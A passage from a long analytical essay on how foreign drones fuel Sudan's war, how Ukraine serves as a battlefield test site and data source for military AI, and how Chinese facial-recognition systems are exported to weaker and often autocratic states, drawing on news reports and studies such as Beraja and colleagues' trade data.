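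Foreign weapons almost certainly increased Sudan's losses. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that long-range drones had brought the war to previously peaceful areas (Türk (2026), in *Remarks to the Interactive Dialogue on the human rights situation*). Outside powers are also arming opposite sides, which tends to prolong civil wars. But the UAE, Turkey and Iran probably would not have sent fewer drones if the United States and China had been on worse terms. Worse relations might also have led the two great powers to join in on opposite sides.

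Local demand and regional rivalry explain more. Both Sudanese forces wanted weapons, and gold helped them pay. Egypt wants a friendly army upstream on the Nile, Russia wants a naval base in Sudan, and the UAE has commercial interests in the country's gold, farmland and ports. Türk described the war as "a proxy battle for resources". The Chinese manufacturers' most likely motive is profit. There is no public evidence that Beijing meant its weapons to reach the RSF, although Amnesty argues that China has a duty under the Arms Trade Treaty to prevent such transfers.

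These regional powers had done much the same in Libya, where Turkey supplied the Tripoli government with Bayraktar TB2 drones and the UAE supported Haftar. The UN panel recorded at least nine Wing Loong IIs that the UAE moved from a Libyan base to Egypt in February 2020. The United States and China were in a trade war for much of that period. Ethiopia used Turkish, Chinese and Iranian drones against Tigrayan rebels soon afterwards, and Mali and Burkina Faso have since bought Turkish ones. The drone trade with African governments at war thus grew mostly while US–China relations were bad.

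### Restraint, inattention or indulgence?

The great powers may still have given regional powers room to act by holding back. In the 2010s Washington refused to sell the UAE armed drones, largely because of rules meant to limit the spread of missile technology. The UAE bought Chinese drones instead, and its weapons later turned up in other countries' wars. But Washington was trying to stop the technology from spreading, and had no understanding with Beijing to protect.

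Inattention is easier to document. By April 2026 officials were calling the war "abandoned", and allAfrica noted in March that the world was focused on the Middle East. But the main distractions were the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. A more peaceful world might have left diplomats more time for Sudan. Hostility between great powers also did damage, as when Russia vetoed a Security Council ceasefire resolution in November 2024.

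The United States accused the RSF of genocide in January 2025 and imposed sanctions on Hemedti. That September it joined Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the UAE in proposing a truce, even though investigators link two of these partners to the warring sides.

Washington may simply have been unwilling to punish a useful partner. For a country like the UAE, the main risk of arming a side in Sudan is losing access to American weapons or chips, not nuclear war. But American companies want to build data centres in the UAE, and Washington wants to keep the country from moving closer to China. If that is why American pressure has been mild, great-power rivalry has shielded the UAE from punishment, and détente might make punishing it easier.

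No evidence has come to light showing that great-power stability gave regional powers more room to intervene in Sudan. Such evidence could include records of American officials sparing the UAE to protect an understanding with Beijing, or sanctions on arms suppliers becoming rarer whenever US–China relations improved. It could also include written statements by Emirati or Turkish officials that they expected no penalty because the great powers had agreed to leave the region alone.

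Great powers may not be able to compete safely in Sudan. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) includes Sudan's war among the smaller wars most likely to draw great powers into conflict, because six outside states are involved and American and Russian naval forces operate close to each other.

### Why a record number of conflicts proves little

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) defines a state-based conflict as a dispute over government or territory that involves at least one state and kills at least 25 people in battle in a year. It recorded 61 such conflicts in 2024, up from 59 the year before and then the most since the data began in 1946. The number rose to 65 in 2025. These included thirteen wars, the most since 1992, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

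These totals don't prove that great powers are exporting their conflicts, partly because a count gives every conflict the same weight. Russia's war in Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62% of all battle deaths, yet it counts the same as a border clash that kills 25. One country can also have several conflicts. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, notes that the 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries. Myanmar had five civil conflicts, and by Rustad's count only 16 countries had just one. If a rebel movement splits and both halves keep fighting, the count can rise even though the war hasn't spread. There are also far more states than in 1946, when the United Nations had 55 members. It now has 193.

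Conflicts between states grew fastest, from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most on record. They included Russia's invasion of Ukraine, in which a great power is using its own army, and fighting between India and Pakistan over their own dispute. This also doesn't fit well with the claim that the United States and China are shifting their contest onto weaker states. The clearest sign of such a shift would be more civil wars in which the two powers, or their clients, supported opposite sides.

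A better test would count only those wars, adjust for the number of states, and compare calm and tense years in US–China relations. There have been too few calm years since 2018 for that comparison to be very informative.

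## Ukraine as a place to test military AI

Software does more of the targeting in Ukraine than in Sudan, where human crews still choose the drones' targets, and foreign companies and governments study how well it performs. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the Ukrainian government has invited them to test weapons there and to train AI on its combat footage. Ukraine has one of Europe's largest armies, but it is still a weaker state because it depends on arms from powers whose dealings with Russia and China it can't control.

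### When use is also a test

An army's use of a weapon in its own war is also a test when someone outside the war learns from the result. The Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics makes up to 20 changes a month to its products in response to soldiers' comments, according to InternetUA's *Україна випробовує нову зброю за лічені дні, поки Захід витрачає роки* (2026). This is only use, because Ukrainians are improving their own weapons during their own war. If a German company used similar comments to improve a robot and sell it to another army, the use would also be a test.

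Most of the harm that a weapon does during a wartime test would have happened anyway. A drone strike kills a soldier whether or not the developer later studies the results. Testing adds to the burden of the current war only if it changes what happens in that war, for instance because troops rely on a prototype that fails, or because a foreign backer prolongs the war to learn from it. It can also add to the burden in another country if the improved weapon is later used in a war there.

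### What a test range can't supply

A drone pilot normally steers by a video link. Jammers can cut that link, often in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low and close to the enemy. The pilot can instead mark the target and let software follow it from there. Engineers can try this on a test range, but only against jammers whose behaviour they already know. At the front, the enemy keeps changing frequencies and methods, so software that works in March may fail in June. According to UK Defence Journal, Ukraine has data on electronic warfare and target recognition, among other subjects, that armies could hardly gather in peacetime.

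Deception is just as hard to imitate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program recognises 95% of real tanks but also mistakes 5% of other objects for tanks.

| Place | Real tanks per 1,000 objects | Tanks found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| Front | 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |

The program works equally well in both places, but at the front nearly everything it scans is something else, such as a decoy, a tractor or a burnt-out wreck. Developers need footage from a real battlefield both to discover this problem and to fix it.

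They also need people to label it. Someone has to mark each tank or gun in a frame so that the model's output can be compared with the right answer. Labelled footage is scarcer than raw video. Ukraine's main collection contains more than 5 million labelled frames, which would make only about 46 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second, although the frames come from tens of thousands of flights. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage from the war.

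### How Ukraine's programmes work

Ukraine was inviting arms makers to test their weapons in the war as early as 2022 (iHLS, *Ukraine Invites Manufacturers to Test Their Weapons on The Battlefield*). The formal scheme, "Test in Ukraine", began in July 2025. Brave1, a state-backed body that supports defence companies, runs it. A company sends its product, trains Ukrainians online to use it, and waits for their report (Reuters, *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons*, 2025).

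Business Insider's *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026) reports that companies with a permit can first have their products evaluated away from the front, at a proving ground in near-combat conditions. Some companies later receive data and comments from front-line use. Germany's Diehl was the first company to complete a trial, with a ground robot, according to the Ukrainian government site Digital State.

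DSEI Gateway News' *‘Test in Ukraine’ initiative attracts 45 international companies* (2025) reported that 45 companies had applied to the scheme after two weeks. By May 2026 hundreds had applied and dozens were testing products, some of them on the battlefield, according to Brave1's chief executive, who has an interest in promoting the programme. The later figures don't show how many of the products used AI.

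Occam Industries, a British startup that makes AI software for drones, shows how use and testing overlap in Ukraine. Its software worked in early trials, but the European-made equipment carrying it wasn't suited to conditions at the front. Brave1 introduced Occam to Ukrainian manufacturers, and by May their drones were heading for the battlefield with Occam's software. Occam's chief executive told UKTN (2026) that Ukraine is "not a pilot or test market". That is fair from the point of view of the Ukrainian soldiers who receive the drones, but Occam can also sell what it learns there to other armies.

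Separately, Ukraine opened its battlefield data in March 2026 to allies who wanted to train drone software (Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026)). Britain became the first foreign partner in Avengers AI Labs, the platform that holds the labelled frames, under an agreement signed in Kyiv on 24 August. Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the data to protect soldiers who are still fighting, and British companies must train their models inside a secure system without downloading the footage (Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026)).

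Ukraine has the Brave1 Dataroom for its own companies, which uses software from the American data company Palantir (Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). TrophyLab is a digital catalogue of schematics and data on captured Russian equipment (Thomas (2026), in *Ukraine’s TrophyLab a hit as hundreds of arms firms seek access*).

| Programme | What users get | Latest figures |
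|---|---|---|
| Test in Ukraine | Trials by Ukrainian specialists and troops | Hundreds of applicants, dozens testing (May 2026) |
| Avengers AI Labs | Labelled combat footage for training models | More than 5 million frames, up to 12 British companies invited (September 2026) |
| Brave1 Dataroom | Battlefield data for vetted developers | More than 100 Ukrainian companies (June 2026) |
| TrophyLab | Schematics and data on Russian equipment | More than 650 applications, nearly 400 of them foreign (October 2026) |

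The TrophyLab count comes from The Ukrainian Tribune's *Nearly 400 foreign companies apply for access to Ukraine's database* (2026).

### AI on both sides

Russia's Lancet loitering munition carries computer modules made by the American company Nvidia. Kempkey and colleagues report that these let it recognise targets in the last phase of its flight. Ukraine's Avengers system was finding about 12,000 Russian targets a week in September 2024. By August 2026, Ukrainian systems were analysing more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and helping to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time, according to Ukrainian figures cited in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026).

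The 70% figure measures how often the software helps find a target. It doesn't measure how often the software raises a false alarm, which could be most of the time, as the tank example shows. A person who checks each alarm will catch many of these mistakes, but a drone that acts on its own alarms won't have that check.

People still steer most of the drones. Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) reports that drones cause roughly 75% of the war's casualties, but Occam says most drone operations still rely on continuous human control. Occam has an interest in making its rivals sound old-fashioned, but Kempkey and colleagues also found that neither side had yet fielded fully autonomous swarms. Most of the people killed by drones in Ukraine were therefore probably not killed by AI-enabled weapons.

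### Who gains and who pays

Companies gain a selling point when their technology is used in Ukraine. The US International Trade Administration's *Ukraine Country Commercial Guide* calls the country "a rare chance to field-test weapons". Elliott Murphy of ADS, a British defence industry association, expects customers to ask whether a company's technology is in use in Ukraine and, "If not, why not?" (Rozouvan, in *Ukrainian partnerships grow as strategic advantage for Europe*). A head of procurement at Ukraine's defence ministry complained in the same article about companies that open an office in the country and claim a presence there.

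The "battle-tested" label can also be misleading. In an earlier dispute over such marketing, Bryan Sardoch of the US–Ukrainian drone developer Bavovna.AI complained that some American drone makers had advertised their help to Ukraine and sold equipment to the US government, but failed to support the soldiers using it (DroneXL, 2024). If he is right, American taxpayers bore some of the cost of the marketing.

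Allied armies gain too, sometimes in ways that have little to do with Ukraine. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes a pilot project that uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into an AI sensor. The sensor will first protect a British defence site from spies and "protestors", and could later guard prisons and railways. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that Britain was also considering using the Avengers data to identify targets.

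Skycutter, a British company with a Ukrainian-designed drone, scored 99.3 and came first in a Pentagon contest to supply cheap drones to American troops, The Kyiv Independent reports. The pilot controls the drone through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind it, which protects the link from radio jamming without any AI. Any comparison of autonomous and remotely piloted drones would have to account for this alternative.

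Ukraine gets better weapons and some political benefit. Shortly before Ukraine signed the AI agreement, Britain allowed the missile maker MBDA to release classified information on British parts of the SCALP long-range missile so that Ukraine could set up assembly lines. But Ukrainians also do much of the work. Staff from Ark Robotics regularly go to the front to test its machines, which the company admits is very dangerous. Oleksii Vyskub, the first deputy defence minister, told Business Insider that Ukrainian drones often need updating every three months and that he could think of only one Western company able to keep up. If a company takes a year to act on soldiers' advice, its next customer may benefit more than those soldiers do.

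Russia also learns from these trials, because its troops can jam, record or capture the weapons that Ukrainians try at the front. By 2023 Russian jamming had made American satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shells so inaccurate that Ukraine largely stopped using them. This was useful for the US Army to learn, but also for Russia's partners.

Kempkey and colleagues describe a community in which Russia, China, Iran and North Korea share battlefield lessons, develop weapons together and help one another evade sanctions. By one estimate they cite, four-fifths of the most important electronics in Russia's drones come from China. North Korea has promised to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that makes Shaheds, Iranian-designed long-range attack drones. China, Iran and North Korea can all learn from the war, while most of the people killed in it are Russian or Ukrainian, although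 North Korea has also sent troops.

### How the lessons reach other wars

Iran provides the clearest example. Russia fires Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukraine, and Kempkey and colleagues find that lessons from their use have influenced weapons that Iran later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Testing in Ukraine may therefore expose people in the Middle East who had no part in the war to more dangerous drones.

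Defences spread too. Demand for Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones rose after Iran attacked its neighbours with drones in 2026, and Ukraine signed security deals with Middle Eastern countries that spring. In *Ukraine could lift arms-exports ban this year as would-be buyers line up*, Adamowski (2026) suggests that Gulf states could be among the first large buyers of Ukraine's air defences. Richer states will find it easier than Yemen to pay for that protection.

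The evidence from Mexico is weaker. Kempkey and colleagues cite reports from 2025 that people linked to drug cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign volunteer force to learn to fly drones. But cartel drone attacks had already risen from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, so this training can't have started the trend. The cartels also seem to have gained piloting skill, and there is no sign so far that they have gained AI.

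### Did anyone agree to this?

Ukraine's government offered its wartime combat data to allies, and Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, called the data a "card" in negotiations with other nations, according to The Independent's *Ukraine offers valuable wartime combat data to allies*. Ukraine chose its first partner and set conditions on the data, whereas the Marshallese had no comparable control over American nuclear tests in their islands.

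But Ukraine made the offer because it needs weapons to survive, so it can't easily hold out for better terms. It could probably turn away any single startup, but it would find it much harder to refuse a country that supplies its air-defence missiles. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026) points out that public statements about the Dataroom leave out the data rights and commercial terms, so outsiders can't judge whether the deal is fair.

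Kyiv's consent also doesn't mean that every Ukrainian has consented. A conscript may have little choice about which prototype to use, and civilians in occupied areas live among the targets. Ukrainians never agreed to Russia's testing either. UN investigators concluded in 2025 that Russian drone crews who hunted civilians around the city of Kherson had committed crimes against humanity.

In Gaza, the people under fire had no government that could bargain for them with the army using the technology. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence.

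If +972's account is right, Israel used Lavender mainly to fight its own war, and this became a test to the extent that outsiders learned from it. Israel's defence ministry reported record arms exports of nearly $15 billion for 2024 and credited the weapons' performance in combat. But that total covers everything from missiles to radios, and there is no public evidence that Israel has exported Lavender. Whatever the sales figures, the case differs morally from Ukraine because Ukrainians can at least hope that a successful trial will help protect them, whereas Palestinians in Gaza could expect only to be its targets.

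During four days of fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan used Chinese J-10C fighters, PL-15 air-to-air missiles and HQ-9 air defences, none of which had been used in combat before. India later admitted losing aircraft but didn't say how many. In its annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, alleged that Beijing "opportunistically leveraged the conflict to test and advertise" its weapons (The Star's *China leveraged India-Pakistan conflict to test military edge* (2025)).

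The commission acknowledged that Beijing may not have instigated the fighting, which followed a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir, according to the Indian news site The Wire. India also claimed that China had given Pakistan live information on Indian positions. Pakistan denied this, and China neither confirmed nor denied its degree of involvement, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The commission exists to look for threats from China, and its *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) corrected mistakes in its account of Chinese disinformation after the conflict.

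Outlook India's *US Report Says China Used India-Pakistan Clash To Test Its New Weapons* reports that China offered Pakistan a major new arms package after the fighting. By the definition above, this makes the fighting a test, whether or not Beijing planned it as one. Pakistan's government had bought the weapons and decided to use them, so it consented in a way that Gaza's civilians did not. Villagers on either side of the border had no more say than Gaza's civilians. The allegation mostly concerns jets and missiles, so it is better evidence about arms marketing than about AI.

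### Did stability create the test site?

Nuclear deterrence shaped the West's part in the war in Ukraine. President Biden said in March 2022 that a direct confrontation between NATO and Russia would be World War III, and he refused to send American troops. NATO countries sent weapons, so Ukrainians had to use them and report on how they worked. But Biden held back because he thought the risk of escalation was high, whereas the claim about cost shifting requires leaders who act because they think it is low.

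The argument fits Moscow better. On the first day of the invasion, President Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never experienced. If he counted on nuclear weapons to keep NATO out, deterrence made the invasion safer for Russia, and Ukraine has suffered as a result. Still, deterrence didn't give Putin the control over Ukraine that he wanted, and NATO might not have fought for a country outside the alliance even without the nuclear threat.

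Russia expected to win quickly when it invaded Ukraine, and it had so few long-range attack drones that it turned to Iran for them within months. It did not invade to test weapons. Ukraine became a test site later, because the invasion failed to end the war and Ukraine needed help.

Stability between Washington and Beijing explains even less of Ukraine's role as a testing ground, because their thaw began in May 2026, ten months after Ukraine launched its testing scheme and two months after it opened its data. Foreign armies want the data largely because they fear a future war with Russia or China, so a lasting thaw would probably reduce demand for it.

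There is no public evidence that any Western government has tried to prolong the war for its data. On 4 December 2026 European, Ukrainian and American officials were still preparing for peace talks with Russia, and the European Commission called them "fully aligned and fully prepared" (Fenbert (2026), in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). A ceasefire would end the trials at the front, but partners could keep training models on the recorded footage until new jammers and decoys made it obsolete.

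## China's exports of facial recognition

Most weaker states are not at war, and their governments are more likely to import AI camera networks than AI drones. Chinese companies supply many of these networks. Autocracies and weak democracies have been especially likely to buy them, and some have used them against protesters. Stability between Washington and Beijing explains little of this trade, although a 2025 trade truce suspended an American rule that might have hindered it.

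Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers, then compares it with lists made from other pictures. A phone compares its user's face only with its owner's, while a police system may compare each passer-by with millions of stored faces, such as identity card photographs. The Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks* describes the "safe city" packages that Chinese companies sell, which often include thousands of cameras, software that recognises faces and number plates, and a control room where police can follow people in real time. Sellers also use the term "smart city", which can cover street lighting and traffic control as well.

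### Counting the deals

Customs statistics have no category for AI, so anyone who wants to measure this trade has to find the sales one by one. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, did this for 2008 to 2021:

1. They began with the sources behind the Carnegie Endowment's AI Global Surveillance Index, a 2019 survey by the political scientist Steven Feldstein. Of its 1,300 citations, 313 described an actual international deal.
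2. They searched the website of every company in the index, along with news about it, which gave them 15,351 more sources. Software extracted the buyer, seller and year, and a person checked each deal.
3. They repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in a financial database, in case Carnegie had picked an unusual group.

The data cover 1,636 facial recognition deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had the most deals, with 250 (15%), followed by the United States with 215 (13%). China sold to 83 of the world's 100 largest economies, and the United States sold to 57. In the narrower category of smart-city deals, China had 158 and Germany had 124.

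China's lead in the number of deals was small. The case that it specialises in surveillance rests on a comparison with 16 other categories of advanced goods, such as robots and drones. After Beraja and colleagues adjusted for distance and the size of each economy, China was about as likely as other exporters to sell these goods to a given country. In surveillance AI it had an advantage of 47 percentage points, at least 10 points more than any other exporter. One weakness of the comparison is that customs officers record nearly every shipment of robots, whereas an AI deal enters the data only if someone publicises it.

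Counting deals also doesn't measure their size. Beraja and colleagues found prices for only about 5% of the deals, and among those the median was $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for others.

### Who buys, and when

Beraja and colleagues classified countries by their Polity score, which ranges from −10 (fully autocratic) to 10 (fully democratic). They called countries that scored 7 or more mature democracies and grouped the rest as autocracies and weak democracies.

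| Average number of surveillance AI deals per importing country | 48 mature democracies | 52 autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much facial recognition overall as autocracies and weak democracies did, partly because they are richer. China's deals were split almost evenly between the two groups. Its other advanced exports were no more likely to go to one group than the other, but its surveillance AI was about 22 percentage points more likely to go to an autocracy or weak democracy. For American surveillance AI, the difference was close to zero.

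One possible reason is that American companies refuse some of these customers. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had announced such a policy, the first in 2018. When Beraja and colleagues used only deals from before 2018, the Chinese figure fell to about 17 points and became less certain, but the pattern remained. Chinese aid didn't explain the pattern either, since countries that received more aid were no more likely to buy surveillance AI.

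Beraja and colleagues measured unrest with a database of news reports that covers protests, violence and milder events such as public demands. In autocracies and weak democracies, a large rise in unrest (one standard deviation) went with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a Chinese surveillance deal in the same year. Deals did not become more common in the years before the unrest or the two years after it. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed the same pattern, which suggests that these governments were looking for several ways to keep control. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did purchases of American surveillance AI.

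The estimate is not very precise. The simplest version just misses the usual standard for statistical significance, and adding more controls brings it just past that standard. Large public contracts also tend to take longer than a few months to negotiate, so unrest may have sped up some deals that were already under way.

Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. Beraja and colleagues think both may have happened because governments were tightening political control, and they don't claim that the technology caused the decline. Of the 21 heavier buyers, 1 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 other countries. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 11% of the time.

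All these results are based on announced sales, so they leave out secret contracts and include some systems that may never have worked. They also don't measure how the police used the cameras or whether crime fell.

### Newer figures, and what they count

Carnegie's index is now mainly of historical interest. More recently, in March 2026, the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research centre, looked at 11 African countries: Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that their governments had spent at least $2 billion on Chinese systems for watching public spaces. The report's co-editor, Wairagala Wakabi, thinks the true total is probably higher, according to CIVICUS's *AI* (2026).

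Nigeria accounts for more than $470 million of the $2 billion, or nearly a quarter, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). That is close to the price of a camera and police communications network that Nigeria ordered from the Chinese company ZTE in 2010. Nigerian legislators later investigated why much of the network didn't work. If the two figures refer to the same project, a large share of the $2 billion bought very little surveillance.

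The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) gives an earlier figure that seems much larger, though it covers only five countries. It includes all kinds of digital surveillance, and suppliers from the United States, Britain, the European Union and Israel as well as China, so comparing the two totals can't show whether spending has risen or fallen.

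Counts of countries vary for similar reasons. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries* gives estimates from 47 to more than 100 countries, depending on which parts of a smart city are counted. Jili (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, counts only African governments that use Huawei's surveillance technology. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, reports numbers of cameras based on the IDS research.

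| Source | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Beraja and colleagues | Announced Chinese deals worldwide, 2008–21 | 250 |
| IPS | Money that 11 African governments have spent on Chinese public-space surveillance | At least $2 billion in total |
| Institute of Development Studies | Money that five African governments spend on digital surveillance from all suppliers | At least $1 billion a year |
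| ADF Magazine | Smart cameras in a typical African purchase | 2,000 to 5,000 |
| Jili | African governments using Huawei surveillance technology | 16 |
| *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies* | Countries that have bought the AI surveillance parts of Chinese smart cities | 47 to 65 |
| *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies* | Countries that had bought any Chinese smart-city technology by 2019 | More than 100 |

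### Do sellers or buyers drive the trade?

Chinese companies had a head start because their government was a large customer. Police forces in China bought facial recognition partly to suppress unrest, and the companies that supplied them got access to huge amounts of street video, which they could use to improve their software. In earlier work, Beraja and colleagues found that companies became more likely to export after winning such contracts.

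Beijing also helps with sales. CSIS's *China’s Smart Cities in Africa* describes the transfer of this technology as part of China's security diplomacy on the continent. Feldstein noted in 2019 that Chinese sales pitches often came with cheap loans. Semafor cites a $250 million loan from the state-owned China Eximbank that was tied to Chinese equipment. Beraja and colleagues think the government may also subsidise exports to autocracies as part of its foreign policy, but they couldn't test this with their data.

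Buyers have their own reasons for choosing Chinese surveillance technology. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) points to affordable prices, gaps in infrastructure, local threats to public safety and Chinese diplomacy. In a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, the political scientist Sheena Greitens found that countries strategically important to China were more likely to adopt its surveillance systems, but so were countries with high crime rates. Feldstein's index also showed that about half of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, so interest in the technology is not limited to China's friends.

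The finding about unrest supports the view that demand from buyers drives the exports. A Chinese export drive would be unlikely to reach each country in the year its citizens protested, whereas a worried government would start shopping then. Loans probably matter more for how much a poor government can buy, and its taxpayers, who must repay them, end up paying for their own surveillance. In either case, the motives are profit, Chinese influence and local demand, none of which requires calm relations between the United States and China.

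### Crime and repression

Cameras can reduce crime. In 2019 the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research on CCTV and found that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. Cameras had the strongest effect in car parks and no clear effect on violent crime. The economists Ignacio Munyo and Martín Rossi found that crime fell by about 20% in monitored parts of Montevideo, Uruguay. But this research mostly concerned ordinary cameras, so it doesn't show what facial recognition adds.

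Evidence from Africa is much weaker. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46% in one year in the parts of Kenya its system covered. Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin checked this claim in 2019 and found that police statistics showed a much smaller drop in Nairobi, followed by an increase. Everhem's *The Digital Enclosure of Africa*, an unsigned article, says there is no empirical evidence that the $2 billion of African spending has reduced crime. This may only mean that few people have looked. Reported crime is also a poor measure, because a new control room can lead people to report more crimes.

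Researchers at IDS found that governments often used systems meant for public safety against political opponents, peaceful dissidents and human-rights activists, according to the South China Morning Post. CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026) covers their findings by country, including surveillance around Kenya's protests of 2024 and 2025. In Uganda, more than 50 people died in November 2020 when security forces put down protests over the arrest of an opposition candidate. Police later said they had used Huawei's cameras and facial recognition to track down suspects, and had arrested more than 800 people.

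It's harder to say how much the technology added. Uganda's police were arresting opposition supporters long before they had smart cameras, and they also use informers and phone records to find people. The cameras probably sped up the arrests and helped police identify some protesters who would otherwise have stayed anonymous. People who stay home for fear of being identified are also harmed, but they don't appear in arrest figures. According to ADF Magazine, none of the 11 countries gives citizens an adequate way to get redress when a system makes a mistake.

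### Zimbabwe and CloudWalk

In March 2018 CloudWalk, a facial recognition company from Guangzhou, signed an agreement with the government of Zimbabwe to supply AI for finance, public security and airports. Marbridge Daily's *CloudWalk to Provide AI Tech and Equipment for Zimbabwe's Finance, Security Industries* (2018) calls this the Chinese AI industry's first project in Africa and "a test for exports of AI technologies".

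Zimbabwe could also provide pictures of African faces, which the company wanted for training its software. Developers train facial recognition on multiple pictures of many people, until the software produces similar numbers for pictures of the same person and different numbers for pictures of different people. If almost all the pictures show East Asian faces, the software learns little about what distinguishes one African face from another and confuses them more often. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs on a simpler task, identifying a person's sex. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

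Zimbabwe's electoral commission had just photographed more than five million voters for the 2018 election. According to Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China’s AI aspirations) threw a wrench* (2020), Zimbabwe's deal with CloudWalk allowed the company to train its software on citizens' data. The voter roll has only one picture of each person, but an identity card or an airport camera could supply another for training. If the voter photographs were used this way, Zimbabwe would have traded pictures that its citizens had posed for in order to vote. Ukraine, by comparison, lets foreign companies train on its combat footage only inside a system that Ukraine controls.

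Accounts of what happened next conflict. Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages* reported early progress and said Guangzhou's local government had helped arrange the deal. The Engine Room's *Digital ID in Zimbabwe* says the Zimbabwean government eventually realised what the data was worth to China and demanded better terms, which led Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, to make an offer. In 2022, Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* said in its text that the company was only "getting nearer" to a database of all registered voters. In 2023, Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* said CloudWalk was already harvesting the data of millions of voters for processing in China.

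The agreement was real, but there is no public proof that Zimbabwe handed over its voters' facial data or that CloudWalk built the national system. Other companies seem to have won most of the business. Hikvision donated facial recognition equipment for Zimbabwe's borders in June 2018. In 2020 the government paid Huawei $20 million, the first part of a $100 million contract for police surveillance. NewsDay's *Zimbabwe is installing AI traffic cameras* names Huawei and Hikvision as the main suppliers of the country's public surveillance.

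Writers who say that Chinese companies use Africa as a laboratory often cite CloudWalk's deal with Zimbabwe as proof. The deal does show that a company wanted a poorer country's data and that the government was willing to discuss it without asking its citizens. The Engine Room's account also suggests that the government had some bargaining power, because a second Chinese company was interested. But the government would have received the money or equipment, while voters would have borne the risk to their privacy.

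### Exports grew as relations worsened

More than half the deals that Beraja and colleagues found date from 2018 to 2021, the last four of the 14 years they covered. Relations between the United States and China worsened during that period, as the two countries began a trade war, Washington restricted sales to China's largest surveillance companies, and the pandemic added to the strain. If stability caused these exports, they should have grown fastest when relations were calm. Nuclear deterrence can't explain the growth either, since both countries had nuclear weapons throughout the 14 years.

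Hostility did not necessarily cause the exports. Facial recognition became much more accurate in the mid-2010s, so sales would probably have risen in any political climate. Recent deals are also easier to find online than old ones, which may make the increase look larger than it was.

Hostility may still have pushed some sales towards weaker states. In November 2022 the United States banned approvals of new Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision equipment, and Britain told government departments to stop installing Chinese cameras at sensitive sites. A company that loses customers in rich countries has more reason to look for them in Africa or Latin America. Beraja and colleagues' data end too early to test this, and the IDS total has no yearly breakdown.

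### How the trade truce might increase exports

Détente could have the opposite effect, for example through American export controls. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that can't buy most American technology without a licence. It added Huawei in May 2019. It added Hikvision and several facial recognition companies that October, and CloudWalk in 2020, for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in China's Xinjiang region.

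For years the restrictions did not automatically apply to a listed company's subsidiaries, so an unlisted subsidiary could often buy what its parent couldn't. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations together owned at least 50% (Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025)).

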